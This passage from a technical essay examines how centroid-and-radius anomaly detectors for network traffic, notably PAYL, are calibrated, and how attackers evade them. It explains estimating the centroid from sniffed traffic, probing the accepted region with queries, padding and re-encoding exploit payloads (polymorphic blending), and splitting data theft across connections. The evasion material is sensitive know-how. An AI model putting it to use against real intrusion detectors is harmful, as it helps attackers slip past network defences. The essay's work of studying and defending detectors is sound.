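Experiments often use far fewer. In one of their tests, Kloft and Laskov drew 250 normal web requests, computed the centroid and fixed the radius for α = 0.001 on the same requests. One request in 250 is already 0.4%, so the only way to meet the target is to allow no alarms at all, which puts r at the farthest request. This does not achieve a rate of 0.001 on new traffic. Even if the 250 requests had been held out, a new normal request would have a 1 in 251 chance of lying farther out than all of them, so the expected false-positive rate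 would be 0.4%, four times the target. Conformal calibration fails in the opposite direction. With 250 calibration events the smallest possible p-value is 1/251, which is greater than 0.001, so the detector never raises an alarm. It needs at least 999 calibration events before it can raise any. (In a later test, Kloft and Laskov estimated the quantile from 100 random subsamples of their normal requests, which makes the result less dependent on one draw.)

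When the farthest event sets the radius, a single odd but harmless event can enlarge the whole accepted region. In the Gaussian case with two features, the farthest of 250 events typically lies about 3.4 from the centroid. If a misconfigured program produces one event at a distance of 6, the radius becomes 6, and the detector accepts anything within that distance, even in directions unrelated to the misconfigured program.

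Undetected attacks in the calibration data have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the reference data make conformal calibration too conservative, so it raises fewer alarms than the target allows. With 10,000 calibration events and a target of 0.001, ten distant attacks can account for all ten of the largest distances. The radius then extends to the nearest of those attacks.

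Even with a larger sample, the false-positive rate depends partly on which calibration events were drawn. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the rate for any one set can exceed the target. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for n calibration events and a target rate α, the achieved rate follows a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 calibration events and a target of 0.1%, one operator in twenty gets a rate above 0.3%. With 10,000 events, one in twenty gets a rate above 0.16%.

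Greater certainty of meeting the false-positive target requires a larger radius. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) calculates this stricter threshold from the size of the calibration set and the risk the operator will accept. With 10,000 calibration events, raising r from the tenth-largest distance to the fifth-largest gives at least 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is no higher than 0.1%.

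An operator could instead try to control the share of alarms that are false, which is the concern of the base-rate argument. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for doing this with batches of events. The procedure sorts the p-values of all m events in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms, and flags those k events. It still needs a lot of data. With q = 0.1, flagging ten attacks among a million events requires their p-values to be at most 10 × 0.1 / 1,000,000, or one in a million. The smallest p-value possible with n normal events in the calibration set is 1/(n + 1), so the set has to contain about a million of them.

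### When normal traffic changes

A radius that meets the target may no longer meet it a month later. In PAYL's test on Columbia University's web server, the threshold flagged 0.0084% of packets in the August training traffic. The same threshold flagged 1.3% of packets in September, about 150 times the August share, largely because of the PDF uploads.

Some of the September alarms were correct, since the traffic included real attacks. Wang and Stolfo judged that, apart from the PDF files, more than 95% of the flagged packets were truly unusual. Some of these were probably harmless, though, such as requests in which a privacy product had apparently renamed a standard header.

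The new uploads may not explain the whole increase either. When Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on September traffic and tested it on August traffic, it flagged 0.21% of packets, 25 times the rate of the model trained on August traffic. PDF files cannot be the main reason, because hardly any had reached the server in August. Part of the difference may arise because PAYL fits its own training traffic better than any other traffic. A test on held-out traffic from the same month would have separated this effect from real change in the traffic, but Wang and Stolfo did not report one.

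Hegde and colleagues set their threshold on held-out data but still missed their target false-positive rate of about 1%. The held-out data was a later part of the same recording from one car. In the rest of the recording, the rate ranged from 0.4% to 14.7%, depending on which type of attack the recording contained. On a second dataset, it was mostly between 2% and 5%. When they transferred the detector from one dataset to another without recalibrating it, it flagged every normal sample.

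*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) recommends recalibrating with recent traffic when drift is observed instead of on a fixed schedule. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to detect drift using a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new event, where p is the event's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If the traffic still matches the calibration set and each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. A single fixed calibration set does not ensure the second condition. A sustained rise means that normal traffic has probably changed, although a long run of attacks could have the same effect.

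Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe adapting an old calibration set by giving more weight to events that have become more common. This would help if the server had always received some PDF files and now received more. It cannot account for kinds of traffic absent from the calibration set, because there are no such events to reweight.

### The pressure to widen the radius

To return to the target after a jump like the one at Columbia, an operator can retrain the detector or raise the threshold. Retraining worked for PAYL, which flagged only 0.092% of the September packets after training on them. But collecting new normal traffic takes time, and someone should check it for attacks before training. Raising the threshold takes effect immediately. Wang and Stolfo suggested that PAYL could adjust its threshold automatically in steps of 128 or 256. Raising it from 256 to 512 would let all payloads,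 not only PDF files, differ by an average of two standard deviations per byte value instead of one.

The operator also learns about false alarms much sooner than about missed attacks. A radius that is too small produces a queue of alerts the same day, but if the radius is too large, missed attacks raise no alerts and the day looks just like one without attacks. An operator who reacts only to false alarms therefore has little reason to reduce the radius once the unusual traffic has stopped, and will tend to increase it over time.

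The quantile rule, μ + kσ, the fitted curve and conformal calibration all use only the distances of events that the operator believes to be normal, so they use attack data only if it has contaminated the calibration set by accident. A detector can therefore meet its false-positive target exactly and still be useless. If it gave every event a random score, conformal calibration at α = 0.001 would still limit false alarms to 0.1% of normal events, but the detector would catch only about 0.1% of attacks. Hennhöfer and colleagues also note that the guarantee holds regardless of how well the score separates attacks from normal events, but that the number of attacks the detector finds depends on this separation.

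Even with a good score, a lower false-positive target lets more attacks through. In the Gaussian case with two features, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.0001 cuts the false alarms on a million events from 1,000 to 100 but increases the radius from 3.72 to 4.29, so an attack at a distance of 4 no longer raises an alarm.

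## Why a ball around the mean is easy to enter

Raising the radius lets some attacks through unchanged. The attacker has to modify any attack that still lies outside the ball, and the smallest change that gets it accepted depends only on the radius and the attack's distance from the centroid.

### The shortest way in

Let a be the feature vector of an attack and y any vector that the detector accepts, so that ||y − c|| ≤ r. A route from a to c by way of y cannot be shorter than the straight line, so

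||a − y|| ≥ ||a − c|| − ||y − c|| ≥ ||a − c|| − r

Both sides are equal when y is the point where the straight line from a to c enters the ball. The smallest change therefore runs directly toward the centroid and has length ||a − c|| − r. Each unit that the operator adds to r saves the attacker exactly one unit. (The same derivation works for Mahalanobis distance and for PAYL's score, as long as the size of the change is measured in the same way.)

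Dividing this length by r gives the relative distance δ, the number of radii by which the attack lies outside the ball. To enter the ball, the attack has to move a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of the way to the centroid. An attack one radius outside has to move halfway, and one a tenth of a radius outside, 9% of the way.

The detector trained on five connections has its centroid at (0.5, 0.5) in scaled features and a radius of 0.6. Suppose a thief sends 940 bytes over a connection that lasts 0.78 seconds. The scaled vector is (1.7, 2.1), which is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 from the centroid. To get inside the ball, the thief has to move the vector 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 toward the centroid, which is 70% of the way, so δ is 2.33. The new vector is (0.86, 0.98), a connection of 0.44 seconds and 492 bytes. With a radius of 0.7, the thief could send 524 bytes.

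### How far out real exploits lay

Kloft and Laskov measured δ for attacks on web servers. They used 2,950 harmless requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 exploits from 20 classes, generated with the security-testing toolkit Metasploit. Their features were 3-grams, which are runs of three adjacent bytes. They computed the centroid of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, set the radius for α = 0.001 and took the median distance to the edge of the ball for each class of exploit. They repeated this ten times.

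All 20 classes lay just outside the ball. Their relative distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179, and 15 of the 20 were above 0.15. Moving 5.5% to 15% of the way to the centroid in feature space would be enough to evade the detector.

Yet this type of detector was good at telling exploits from harmless requests. In a separate test that considered only false-positive rates up to 1%, it scored 0.987 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A detector can score this well with a thin margin, because the score depends on how it ranks attacks and normal events, not on how far apart they are.

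The margin may be unusually thin here. Kloft and Laskov normalised the exploits to share the common attributes of harmless requests, so that they differed from harmless requests only in their malicious content. Unaltered exploits would probably lie farther out. The ball also enclosed every training request, so a single odd one could have set the radius. Kloft and Laskov also scaled each request's vector to length 1, because differences in request length otherwise made detection poor. With this scaling, no request can be more than √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centroid, which may also have kept the relative distances small.

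### Where the spare room comes from

The accepted region can be too large because the false-positive target is low, the model has only one centre, or the score has no lower limit.

A low false-positive target enlarges the accepted region of any detector, whatever its shape. In the Gaussian example with two features, an attack at a distance of 5 must move 2.85 to be accepted when α is 0.1, but only 1.28 when α is 0.001. A better model can reduce this effect but cannot remove it.

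A single centre is a problem when normal traffic falls into separate groups. Suppose normal events are split equally between two circles of radius 1, spread evenly over each, and the circles' centres are 10 apart. The mean is midway between them, 5 from each centre, where there are no normal events. A ball around the mean needs a radius of 6 to accept all normal events, which gives it an area of 36π ≈ 113. Two balls, one for each group, have a total area of 2π ≈ 6.3. The single ball is therefore 18 times as large, and 94% of it contains no normal events.

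Unequal groups make this worse. If 90% of the events belong to one circle, the mean is 1 from that circle's centre and 9 from the other's. The ball needs a radius of 10 to cover both circles, which makes it 50 times as large as the two combined. Adding features has a much greater effect. With ten features and equal groups, the ratio is 6¹⁰/2, or about 30 million.

A detector with several centroids, such as Anindya and Kantarcioglu's, avoids most of this empty space. The attacker then aims for the nearest ball, and the smallest change needed to enter it is the minimum of ||a − cᵢ|| − r over all the centres cᵢ.

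The lack of a lower limit matters even when normal traffic forms a single group. The score is zero at the centroid c, so the detector treats c as the most normal event. But with many features, hardly any normal event is close to c. *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares the data to a soap bubble. In the Gaussian example with d features, most events are about √d from the centre, in a thin shell around an almost empty interior.

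With 100 such features and α = 0.001, the radius is 12.2. Only about 1.5 normal events in a billion lie within half that distance of the centroid, yet the detector accepts everything there. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ball centred on zero, which accepts an event whose features are all close to zero even though it looks nothing like the training data. They also found real anomalies near the centre of a ball, but in molecular data rather than network traffic.

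Zhang and colleagues propose a second, smaller radius, so that the detector accepts only events in the shell between the two radii. This would catch an attack that is too close to the mean, but it would miss one altered only enough to enter the ball, because that attack stops at the ball's outer edge, which is part of the shell.

A small increase in the radius can also add an enormous volume. With 100 features, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the radius by only 1.123 but the volume by 1.123¹⁰⁰, or roughly 110,000. The added space contains just 9.9% of normal events. Training data cannot fill such a region. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 events in a ball of radius 5 have a density of 12.7 per unit of volume with two features, 0.06 with five and less than 0.0001 with ten.

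How much the extra volume helps depends on how precisely an attacker can change the features. An attacker who can move straight toward the centroid saves only the 1.3 units by which the radius grew. One with only rough control may benefit more, because more of the possible results now fall inside the ball. The empty inner ball, with half the radius, has only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the total volume, so an attacker would almost never reach it without aiming for it.

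### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who wants to move toward the centroid has to know roughly where it is, and the mean of a modest sample of normal traffic is a good estimate. If V is the total variance of the features, the mean of n independent events has a squared error of V/n on average. A typical normal event is about √V from the centre, so the error is about 1/√n of that distance, regardless of the number of features. This is 10% with 100 events and about 3% with 1,000.

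Kloft and Laskov consider such a sample relatively easy to get, because an attacker who eavesdrops on the protected application sees roughly the same data as the detector. They therefore assume that the attacker knows the model exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a worst case, but the calculation above requires independent events from the right network.

The radius is harder to estimate because it depends on rare, distant events. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, argue that an attacker can guess it roughly from the false-positive and detection rates an operator is likely to want. A rough guess is enough because no score is too low to be accepted, so an unsure attacker can move closer to the centroid. If the attacker's estimate of the centroid is off by e, stopping at a distance of r − e from the estimate guarantees acceptance and adds at most 2e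 to the smallest change needed. In the Gaussian case with 100 features, a sample of 1,000 events gives an e of about 0.32, so the extra change is at most about 5% of the radius.

An attacker could also learn about the ball by sending queries and observing which ones raise an alarm. This is easier when the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as balls, ellipsoids and PAYL's diamond-shaped region do. The line from an accepted vector to a rejected one then crosses the edge exactly once. The attacker can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the edge, and repeat. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length.

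That finds one point on the edge, but usually not the one closest to the attack. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) proved that an attacker can find an accepted vector whose distance from the attack is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The method picks a trial distance and checks whether any accepted vector is that close to the attack. It does this by sampling random points from the accepted region, cutting away a part that cannot contain a solution and repeating this on what is left. If it finds such a vector, it tries a shorter distance, and otherwise a longer one.

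The method never maps the whole edge, which would take exponentially many queries for convex regions in general. If the set of vectors that raise an alarm is convex, instead of the set that the detector accepts, then coming within a fixed percentage of the smallest straight-line change that avoids an alarm takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

Polynomial growth can still be impractical, because the number of queries for an arbitrary convex region is on the order of d⁵, which is ten billion for 100 features. A ball takes far fewer, because d + 1 points on its surface are generally enough to determine its centre and radius. At ten queries per point, 100 features would take about 1,000 queries, or more if the points have to be located very precisely.

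Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, can submit any vector and sees every answer. This is plausible for a public email service, where a spammer can open an account and check which messages arrive. It is much less plausible for a network detector. The alerts go to the system's administrators, so an outsider normally cannot see them, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They leave open whether an attacker could infer the answers indirectly. Even then, each query the detector rejects would alert the administrators.

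### From feature vectors back to traffic

The main objection to the geometric argument is that attackers send packets, not feature vectors. A point just inside the ball helps them only if some real traffic produces it and still does the intended harm.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) state this objection mathematically in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They distinguish the feature space from the problem space, which contains the real objects, such as programs or packets. A realistic attack can use only changes the attacker can make to the object. The changed object must still do what the attacker wants, look plausible to a person inspecting it, and survive any other processing, such as a filter that removes unused code.

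Meeting these conditions usually also alters other features. An attacker who wants to change a vector by Δ ends up changing it by Δ + η, where η is the vector of side effects. The side effects can move the attack toward the accepted region or away from it, and the attacker often cannot calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working disguise can exist only if the feature space contains a solution that respects the known limits on each feature. Such a solution does not always mean that a working disguise exists, but it does when the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features, as with a digital image, where each pixel can be set separately. Attackers lack this control over network traffic for two main reasons.

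Some features are fixed. elShehaby and Matrawy mention the server's replies, whose number, size and timing the attacker does not directly control, and the destination address, which the attacker cannot change without missing the target. Other features, such as a flag that is either 0 or 1, can take only a few values. In Anindya and Kantarcioglu's model, the limit on a feature's change is zero if any change would make the attack harmless. Finding the smallest change within these limits is a standard optimisation problem that existing software can solve.

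The effect on a ball can be worked out directly. Let h be the attack's distance from the centroid counting only the fixed features, and m its distance counting only the others. If h is greater than r, no disguise is possible. Otherwise the changeable features have to come within √(r² − h²) of their means, and the smallest change is

m − √(r² − h²)

The farthest class of exploits in Kloft and Laskov's measurements lies 0.179 radii outside the ball. If the fixed features account for half of such an attack's squared distance from the centroid, the smallest change needed to enter the ball rises from 0.18 to 0.28 radii. If they account for more than 72%, the attack cannot enter the ball.

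Suppose the thief in the example has to send all 940 bytes. The byte count alone then puts the connection 1.6 from the centroid, outside the radius of 0.6, so changing the duration can't bring it inside. But the thief could use two connections, each sending 470 bytes in 0.39 seconds. Both would be 0.48 from the centroid, and the detector would accept them. The shortest-path calculation leaves out this option because it treats the attack as a single event.

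Other features are linked. In an example from elShehaby and Matrawy, an attacker cannot make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. The number of packets also restricts the number of bytes per packet, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that no real flow could produce a vector that violates such a relation.

The 3-grams in Kloft and Laskov's experiment are also linked, because each one shares two bytes with the next. Many combinations of frequencies therefore do not correspond to any sequence of bytes. Scaling gives every request a vector of length 1, but all the points between an exploit and the centroid have a length of less than 1. The shortest path therefore leaves the set of possible requests immediately, and a real exploit would have to move farther than the 5.5% to 15% calculated from the distances in the experiment.

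Because of such restrictions, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes success rates measured in feature space as systematic overestimates. Nassiri et al. (2026) are similarly careful in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, where they interpret their results on network data as a weakness of the model and not as evidence that an attacker could generate the traffic.

elShehaby and Matrawy go further and consider most attacks of this kind impractical. An outsider, they argue, usually does not know which features a detector uses or how it scales them, and so does not know what to change. They add that researchers who do alter real packets have generally not checked whether the altered attack still works.

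There is also evidence that attackers can overcome these restrictions. Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious Android apps by adding code from harmless ones. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they evaded a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against such attacks. Each disguised app took a few minutes to produce on average. Apps may be easier to disguise than network connections, however, because an app can carry extra code without losing its original function. For network traffic, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites a system by Tan and colleagues that alters an attacker's packets as they are sent. Its evasion rate was at least 64.2% against most of the classifiers they tested.

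### Matching normal bytes is hard in theory

Fogla and Lee studied how hard it is to find a disguise that works in real traffic for attacks that carry program code in a packet's payload. In what they call a polymorphic blending attack, the attacker encodes the code so that its bytes look like normal traffic, and includes a key that reverses the encoding on arrival. They asked whether any key would make both the encoded code and the key itself acceptable to the detector.

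They represented the detector as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which byte may come next in each state. For two simple kinds of encoding, they proved that deciding whether a suitable key exists is NP-complete. A proposed key is quick to check, but any method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. They argue that the problem stays hard even if the attacker accepts an approximate match, or if the detector also compares how often each byte occurs.

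The NP-completeness result gives a defender little protection, because it concerns the worst case. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a detector's rules, so that finding a key means solving the puzzle. This shows that some detectors are hard to match, but PAYL's model of single bytes is far simpler, an automaton with only one state. Fogla and Lee ran a commercial optimisation program on the problem for this model. It took 6.5 seconds on average on a laptop processor of the time and found keys within 0.2% of the best possible.

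A more basic obstacle is that the attacker cannot encode everything. The part of the payload that exploits the flaw in the target and the part that decodes the rest must work unencoded, so the attacker can vary them only to a limited extent. If these parts alone put the payload over the threshold, no key can bring it back under. They are like the fixed features in the ball, where an attack cannot get in if h is greater than r.

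### What the distance can still prove

The smallest change in feature space is a lower limit on what a real attacker has to do. If it is larger than any change the attacker can make, the detector is safe from that attack, and the defender does not need to consider packets. If it is small, a working disguise may or may not exist. Relative distances of 0.058 to 0.179 therefore mean that geometry alone does not protect the detector from those exploits, but they do not measure how much work an attacker would have to do.

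The objection does not weaken the argument about the radius. Fixed features, linked features and side effects all shrink Wagner and Soto's set M, the vectors of working attacks, but M does not depend on the radius r. Increasing r only adds vectors to A, the accepted region, so every disguise that worked before still works, and new ones may become possible.

If two detectors use the same features and one accepts everything the other accepts and more, the more permissive one cannot be harder to evade. For example, a single large ball is no harder to evade than two small balls inside it. This comparison does not work for detectors with different features, because a change of a tenth of a radius may be trivial in one set of features and impossible in another.

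## Payload detectors and the tests on PAYL

When Wang and Stolfo introduced PAYL in 2004, they listed resistance to mimicry as a design goal and wrote that the method achieved it. They reasoned that attackers would not know the normal byte distribution at the target site. An attacker would have to record traffic there for a long time, analyse it the way PAYL does, and work out how to pad an attack to match. Wang and Stolfo did not test this, but they planned to compare byte distributions across sites and expected consistent differences to protect all of them.

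In 2005, Wang and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind between one company's web traffic and that of two web servers in Columbia's computer science department. For payloads of the same length, they added up the absolute differences between the mean frequencies of the 256 byte values. This sum, the Manhattan distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no byte values in common. The distances between servers ranged from 0.25 to 0.81, so between 13% and 41% of the bytes in one server's average payload would have to change to match another's. Even the two servers in the same department were 0.37 to 0.61 apart. Wang and colleagues called mimicry "a daunting task".

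These differences make it hard for a worm to use a single disguise everywhere, but they offer little protection against an attacker who can observe traffic to a particular server.

### An attacker with a day of traffic

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) tested PAYL against an attacker who already controls a computer that communicates with the target and can therefore see some normal traffic to it. The attacker also knows that PAYL protects the target and how PAYL learns. The attacker doesn't know the exact threshold but can guess it roughly.

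They recorded about 15 days of web traffic to their department at the Georgia Institute of Technology in November 2004, and checked it for known attacks with Snort and other detectors. PAYL trained on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and the attacker received the last day. They also repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen day for the attacker. (The account of the same experiments in Fogla's dissertation, *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, gives the total as about seven days in one place but still mentions 14 days of training in another.)

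PAYL keeps a separate model for each payload length, so Fogla and colleagues chose three lengths that were common in the traffic and large enough to hold an attack.

| Payload length | PAYL's training packets | Attacker's packets available | Packets until the attacker's estimate settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes | 16,490 | 2,168 | 8 |
| 730 bytes | 540 | 82 | 8 |
| 1,460 bytes | 1,781 | 249 | 14 |

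The last column is for a model that counts single bytes. Against a model that counts pairs of adjacent bytes, the attacker needed 20, 18 and 40 packets. Recording so few packets would take far less time than the long period Wang and Stolfo had expected.

However, they measure when the estimate stopped changing, not how accurate it was. The attacker stopped learning once two more packets changed the estimated mean by less than 0.05 in Manhattan distance. Two packets can change a mean over n packets by at most 4/n, so any traffic would meet this rule by about the 80th packet. There is better evidence that the estimates were good enough. When Fogla and colleagues scored them with PAYL's own model, the scores were well below those of ordinary disguised attacks at every sample size they tried.

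In principle, an attacker needs only one normal packet that PAYL accepts, because an attack with the same length and byte frequencies gets the same score. Any point inside the accepted region can serve as the target, and the centroid is just a convenient one.

### Diluting the attack

Fogla and colleagues used a polymorphic blending attack, a type whose difficulty Fogla and Lee analysed. The original attack was easy to detect because it contained many unprintable characters, while normal web requests are mostly printable. They re-encoded the attack with common byte values and added padding to bring its byte frequencies closer to the normal mean. After blending, the frequencies in a 1,460-byte packet were almost identical to the normal profile.

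The effect of padding is simple to calculate. Suppose that the attack makes up a share s of a packet and has byte frequencies a, while the rest of the packet matches the normal mean c. The packet's feature vector is then

x = s·a + (1 − s)·c, so x − c = s(a − c)

The packet lies on the straight line from the attack to the centroid, which is the shortest route into the accepted region. Real payloads can follow this line, unlike the scaled requests in Kloft and Laskov's experiment, because any mixture of attack and normal bytes is possible.

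PAYL's score is a sum of weighted absolute differences from the mean, so it shrinks in proportion to the attack's share of the packet. An attack that scores 1,000 undiluted stays within a threshold of 167 if it makes up at most a sixth of the packet. To stay within a threshold of 61, it can make up only about a sixteenth. A lower threshold therefore forces the attacker to spread the attack over more packets.

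Longer packets leave more space for padding. *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) later tested variants of the attack generated with software from the Georgia Tech group. When the attack was spread over ten packets, about 290 bytes of each packet could not hold padding, whatever the packet's length. That left 30% of a 418-byte packet for padding and 80% of a 1,460-byte one. Using 100 packets instead of ten freed only 24 more bytes in each.

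### False-positive rate, threshold and attack size

Fogla and colleagues set PAYL's threshold for each of four false-positive rates and counted the packets the attack needed to stay below it. They tried two variants of the re-encoding. The table gives the better result, with the number of packets in brackets after the threshold.

| α | 418 bytes, single | 418 bytes, pairs | 730 bytes, single | 730 bytes, pairs | 1,460 bytes, single | 1,460 bytes, pairs |
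|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 (17) | 373 (12) | 64 (5) | 468 (5) | 75 (3) | 448 (2) |
| 0.01 | 79 (12) | 457 (8) | 144 (2) | 626 (3) | 82 (3) | 531 (2) |
| 0.001 | 126 (5) | 562 (6) | 165 (2) | 671 (3) | 239 (1) | 932 (1) |
| 0.0001 | 167 (5) | 583 (5) | 245 (2) | 805 (2) | 243 (1) | 935 (1) |

For 418-byte packets and single-byte counts, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised the threshold from 61 to 167 and cut the number of packets needed from 17 to 5. For 1,460-byte packets, the number needed fell from 3 to 1. Across the three lengths, the thousandfold reduction in false alarms multiplied the single-byte threshold by 2.7 to 3.8. This increase is larger than in the earlier Gaussian examples, where the radius at most doubled, but much smaller than the tenfold increase in the heavy-tailed example.

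The false-positive target therefore affected how thinly the attacker had to spread the attack across packets, but none of the thresholds stopped it. At α = 0.1, a false-positive rate that no operator could tolerate, an attack of five 730-byte packets still got through.

Spreading the attack over 17 packets of 418 bytes did not increase the total traffic. Those packets came to 7,106 bytes, and the attack had to send about 10,000 bytes to work anyway. Fogla and colleagues made up any shortfall with normal packets. Needing 17 packets would be a greater obstacle for an attack that normally fits in one small packet.

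### One in 10,000, from 540 packets

There are only 540 training packets of 730 bytes, so each is 0.19% of the total. A threshold set on these packets alone should be the same for false-positive rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, because both require that no packet exceeds it. However, the table gives thresholds of 165 and 245.

Fogla and colleagues used the quantile rule but do not explain how it gave these two values. *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (Perdisci, Gu and Lee, 2006) describes applying the rule to a PAYL-style detector's own training data. With 540 packets, this procedure would give the same value twice.

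Linear interpolation between the two highest scores does not explain the values either. It would put the second-highest score at about 89, but about five packets should score above 144, the threshold for α = 0.01. Fogla and colleagues may have used a larger pool of packets, perhaps including other lengths, or fitted a curve to the scores.

There were more packets of the other two lengths, but still few for such low rates. Of the 1,781 packets of 1,460 bytes, about 17 can exceed the threshold at α = 0.01, one at 0.001 and none at 0.0001. If the thresholds came from these packets, fewer than 20 unusual but harmless ones raised the threshold from 82 to 239, much as the file uploads enlarged the radius in the earlier example. Over the same rise, the attack went from needing three packets to needing one.

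The 418-byte results have the best support because they rest on 16,490 packets, of which about 16 exceed the threshold at α = 0.001 and one at α = 0.0001. Verifying a false-positive rate of 0.0001 on new traffic would still take about 30,000 independent normal packets.

The main finding does not depend on the lowest false-positive rates. Even 540 packets are enough to set a rough threshold at α = 0.01, where the attack needed only two packets of 730 bytes.

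### Why counting byte pairs helped little

A model that counts single bytes ignores their order. Counting pairs of adjacent bytes captures some of that order, which should make normal traffic harder to imitate. Attacks scored higher on the pair model, but normal packets did too, so the threshold also had to rise.

The effect is visible in CLET, the existing tool that Fogla and colleagues used as a baseline. CLET disguises attacks by padding them but does not re-encode them to match normal traffic. The table below compares the lowest score of any CLET attack with PAYL's threshold at α = 0.0001. The last column gives the relative distance δ in radii.

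| Length and model | Lowest CLET score | Threshold | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes, single | 872 | 167 | 4.2 |
| 418 bytes, pairs | 1,399 | 583 | 1.4 |
| 730 bytes, single | 652 | 245 | 1.7 |
| 730 bytes, pairs | 1,313 | 805 | 0.63 |
| 1,460 bytes, single | 355 | 243 | 0.46 |
| 1,460 bytes, pairs | 977 | 935 | 0.04 |

PAYL would catch every CLET attack at these thresholds with either model. But switching to pairs more than tripled the thresholds, while the attack scores grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8, so the attacks were closer to the accepted region, relative to its radius, than before.

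Normal packets score higher on byte pairs because so many pairs are possible. A 418-byte payload contains 417 pairs out of 65,536 possibilities. PAYL's training packets of that length contained 4,325 different pairs, and Fogla and colleagues found that new pairs kept appearing as more traffic arrived. A harmless packet can easily contain a few pairs that were absent from the training data. With the smoothing constant of 0.001 that Wang and Stolfo used, each of these adds about 2.4 to the score of a 418-byte packet. Unprintable characters already reveal an undisguised attack in the single-byte counts, so pairs probably add less new evidence against it.

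Blending reduced the pair model's benefit further. Matching every pair exactly is hard in theory, but an approximate match was enough to get below the high thresholds. Of the 12 combinations of length and false-positive rate in the earlier table, the attack needed more packets against the pair model in three, fewer in four and the same number in five. Fogla and colleagues judged the pair model only marginally better at detecting attacks, and doubted that the improvement justified its much greater memory use.

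### How far the result extends

The experiment covered one attack, on a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Media Services, at one site. PAYL could detect unblended attacks on this flaw. Wang and colleagues' 2005 tests included a worm that exploited it, and PAYL detected this worm and three others at all three sites. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, PAYL raised 5.8 to 8 false alarms an hour.

Fogla and colleagues tested only the first version of PAYL. They expected that an attacker could evade the later version, which keeps several centroids for each payload length, with little more than extra learning, but they did not test this. They report scores and packet counts, but do not report running the blended attack against a real machine to see whether it still worked. elShehaby and Matrawy found this gap to be common in this kind of research.

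The attacker also saw more traffic in the experiment than in the scenario, where an attacker who controls one outside computer sees only that computer's traffic to the target. In the experiment, the attacker learned from a full day of traffic to the whole department, which came from the same mixture of visitors as PAYL's training data. One computer's requests might be less typical, but they would still be useful as long as PAYL accepted them, because an attack can imitate any accepted packet.

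Other tests suggest that the weakness is not specific to this attack or to PAYL. Kolesnikov (2005), in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, had already tested a worm that adapts to normal traffic against three anomaly detectors, including PAYL, and none detected it reliably.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vu, in *POCAD*, later tested PAYL on blended versions of a different worm, Code Red. At a false-positive rate of about 0.001, PAYL detected none of them. Two detectors with more elaborate features did better when the attack was spread over five packets, but all three failed at a false-positive rate of 0.00001 when it was spread over ten. The normal traffic came from the simulated 1999 DARPA data, whose quirks can distort results. The test was also not fully independent, because it used software and attack data published by Perdisci, who had worked on the original experiment.

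It is less clear how often real attackers used blending attacks. In *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) wrote that these attacks were already in use, but also that they were only beginning to appear. Stolfo, who had helped design PAYL, was a co-author.

### The reply from PAYL's designers

In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo introduced Anagram, a detector that looks for longer byte sequences absent from normal traffic. Two years after the claim that PAYL resisted mimicry, they conceded that proper padding could easily evade it because it models only single bytes. They credited earlier work by Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee with demonstrating this. They added that most researchers had correctly suspected the weakness, and in a footnote they counted themselves among those researchers.

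They attribute the failure more to the features, which are single-byte counts, than to the threshold. If an attacker can give an attack normal byte frequencies and it still works, no radius around the mean can exclude it without also excluding normal traffic.

### What encryption changed

PAYL has to read packet contents, which was straightforward for most web traffic in 2004, but browsers and servers now encrypt most of it. Encrypted traffic contains all byte values about equally often, so PAYL cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless request, and the attacker does not need to match the attack's byte frequencies to those of normal traffic.

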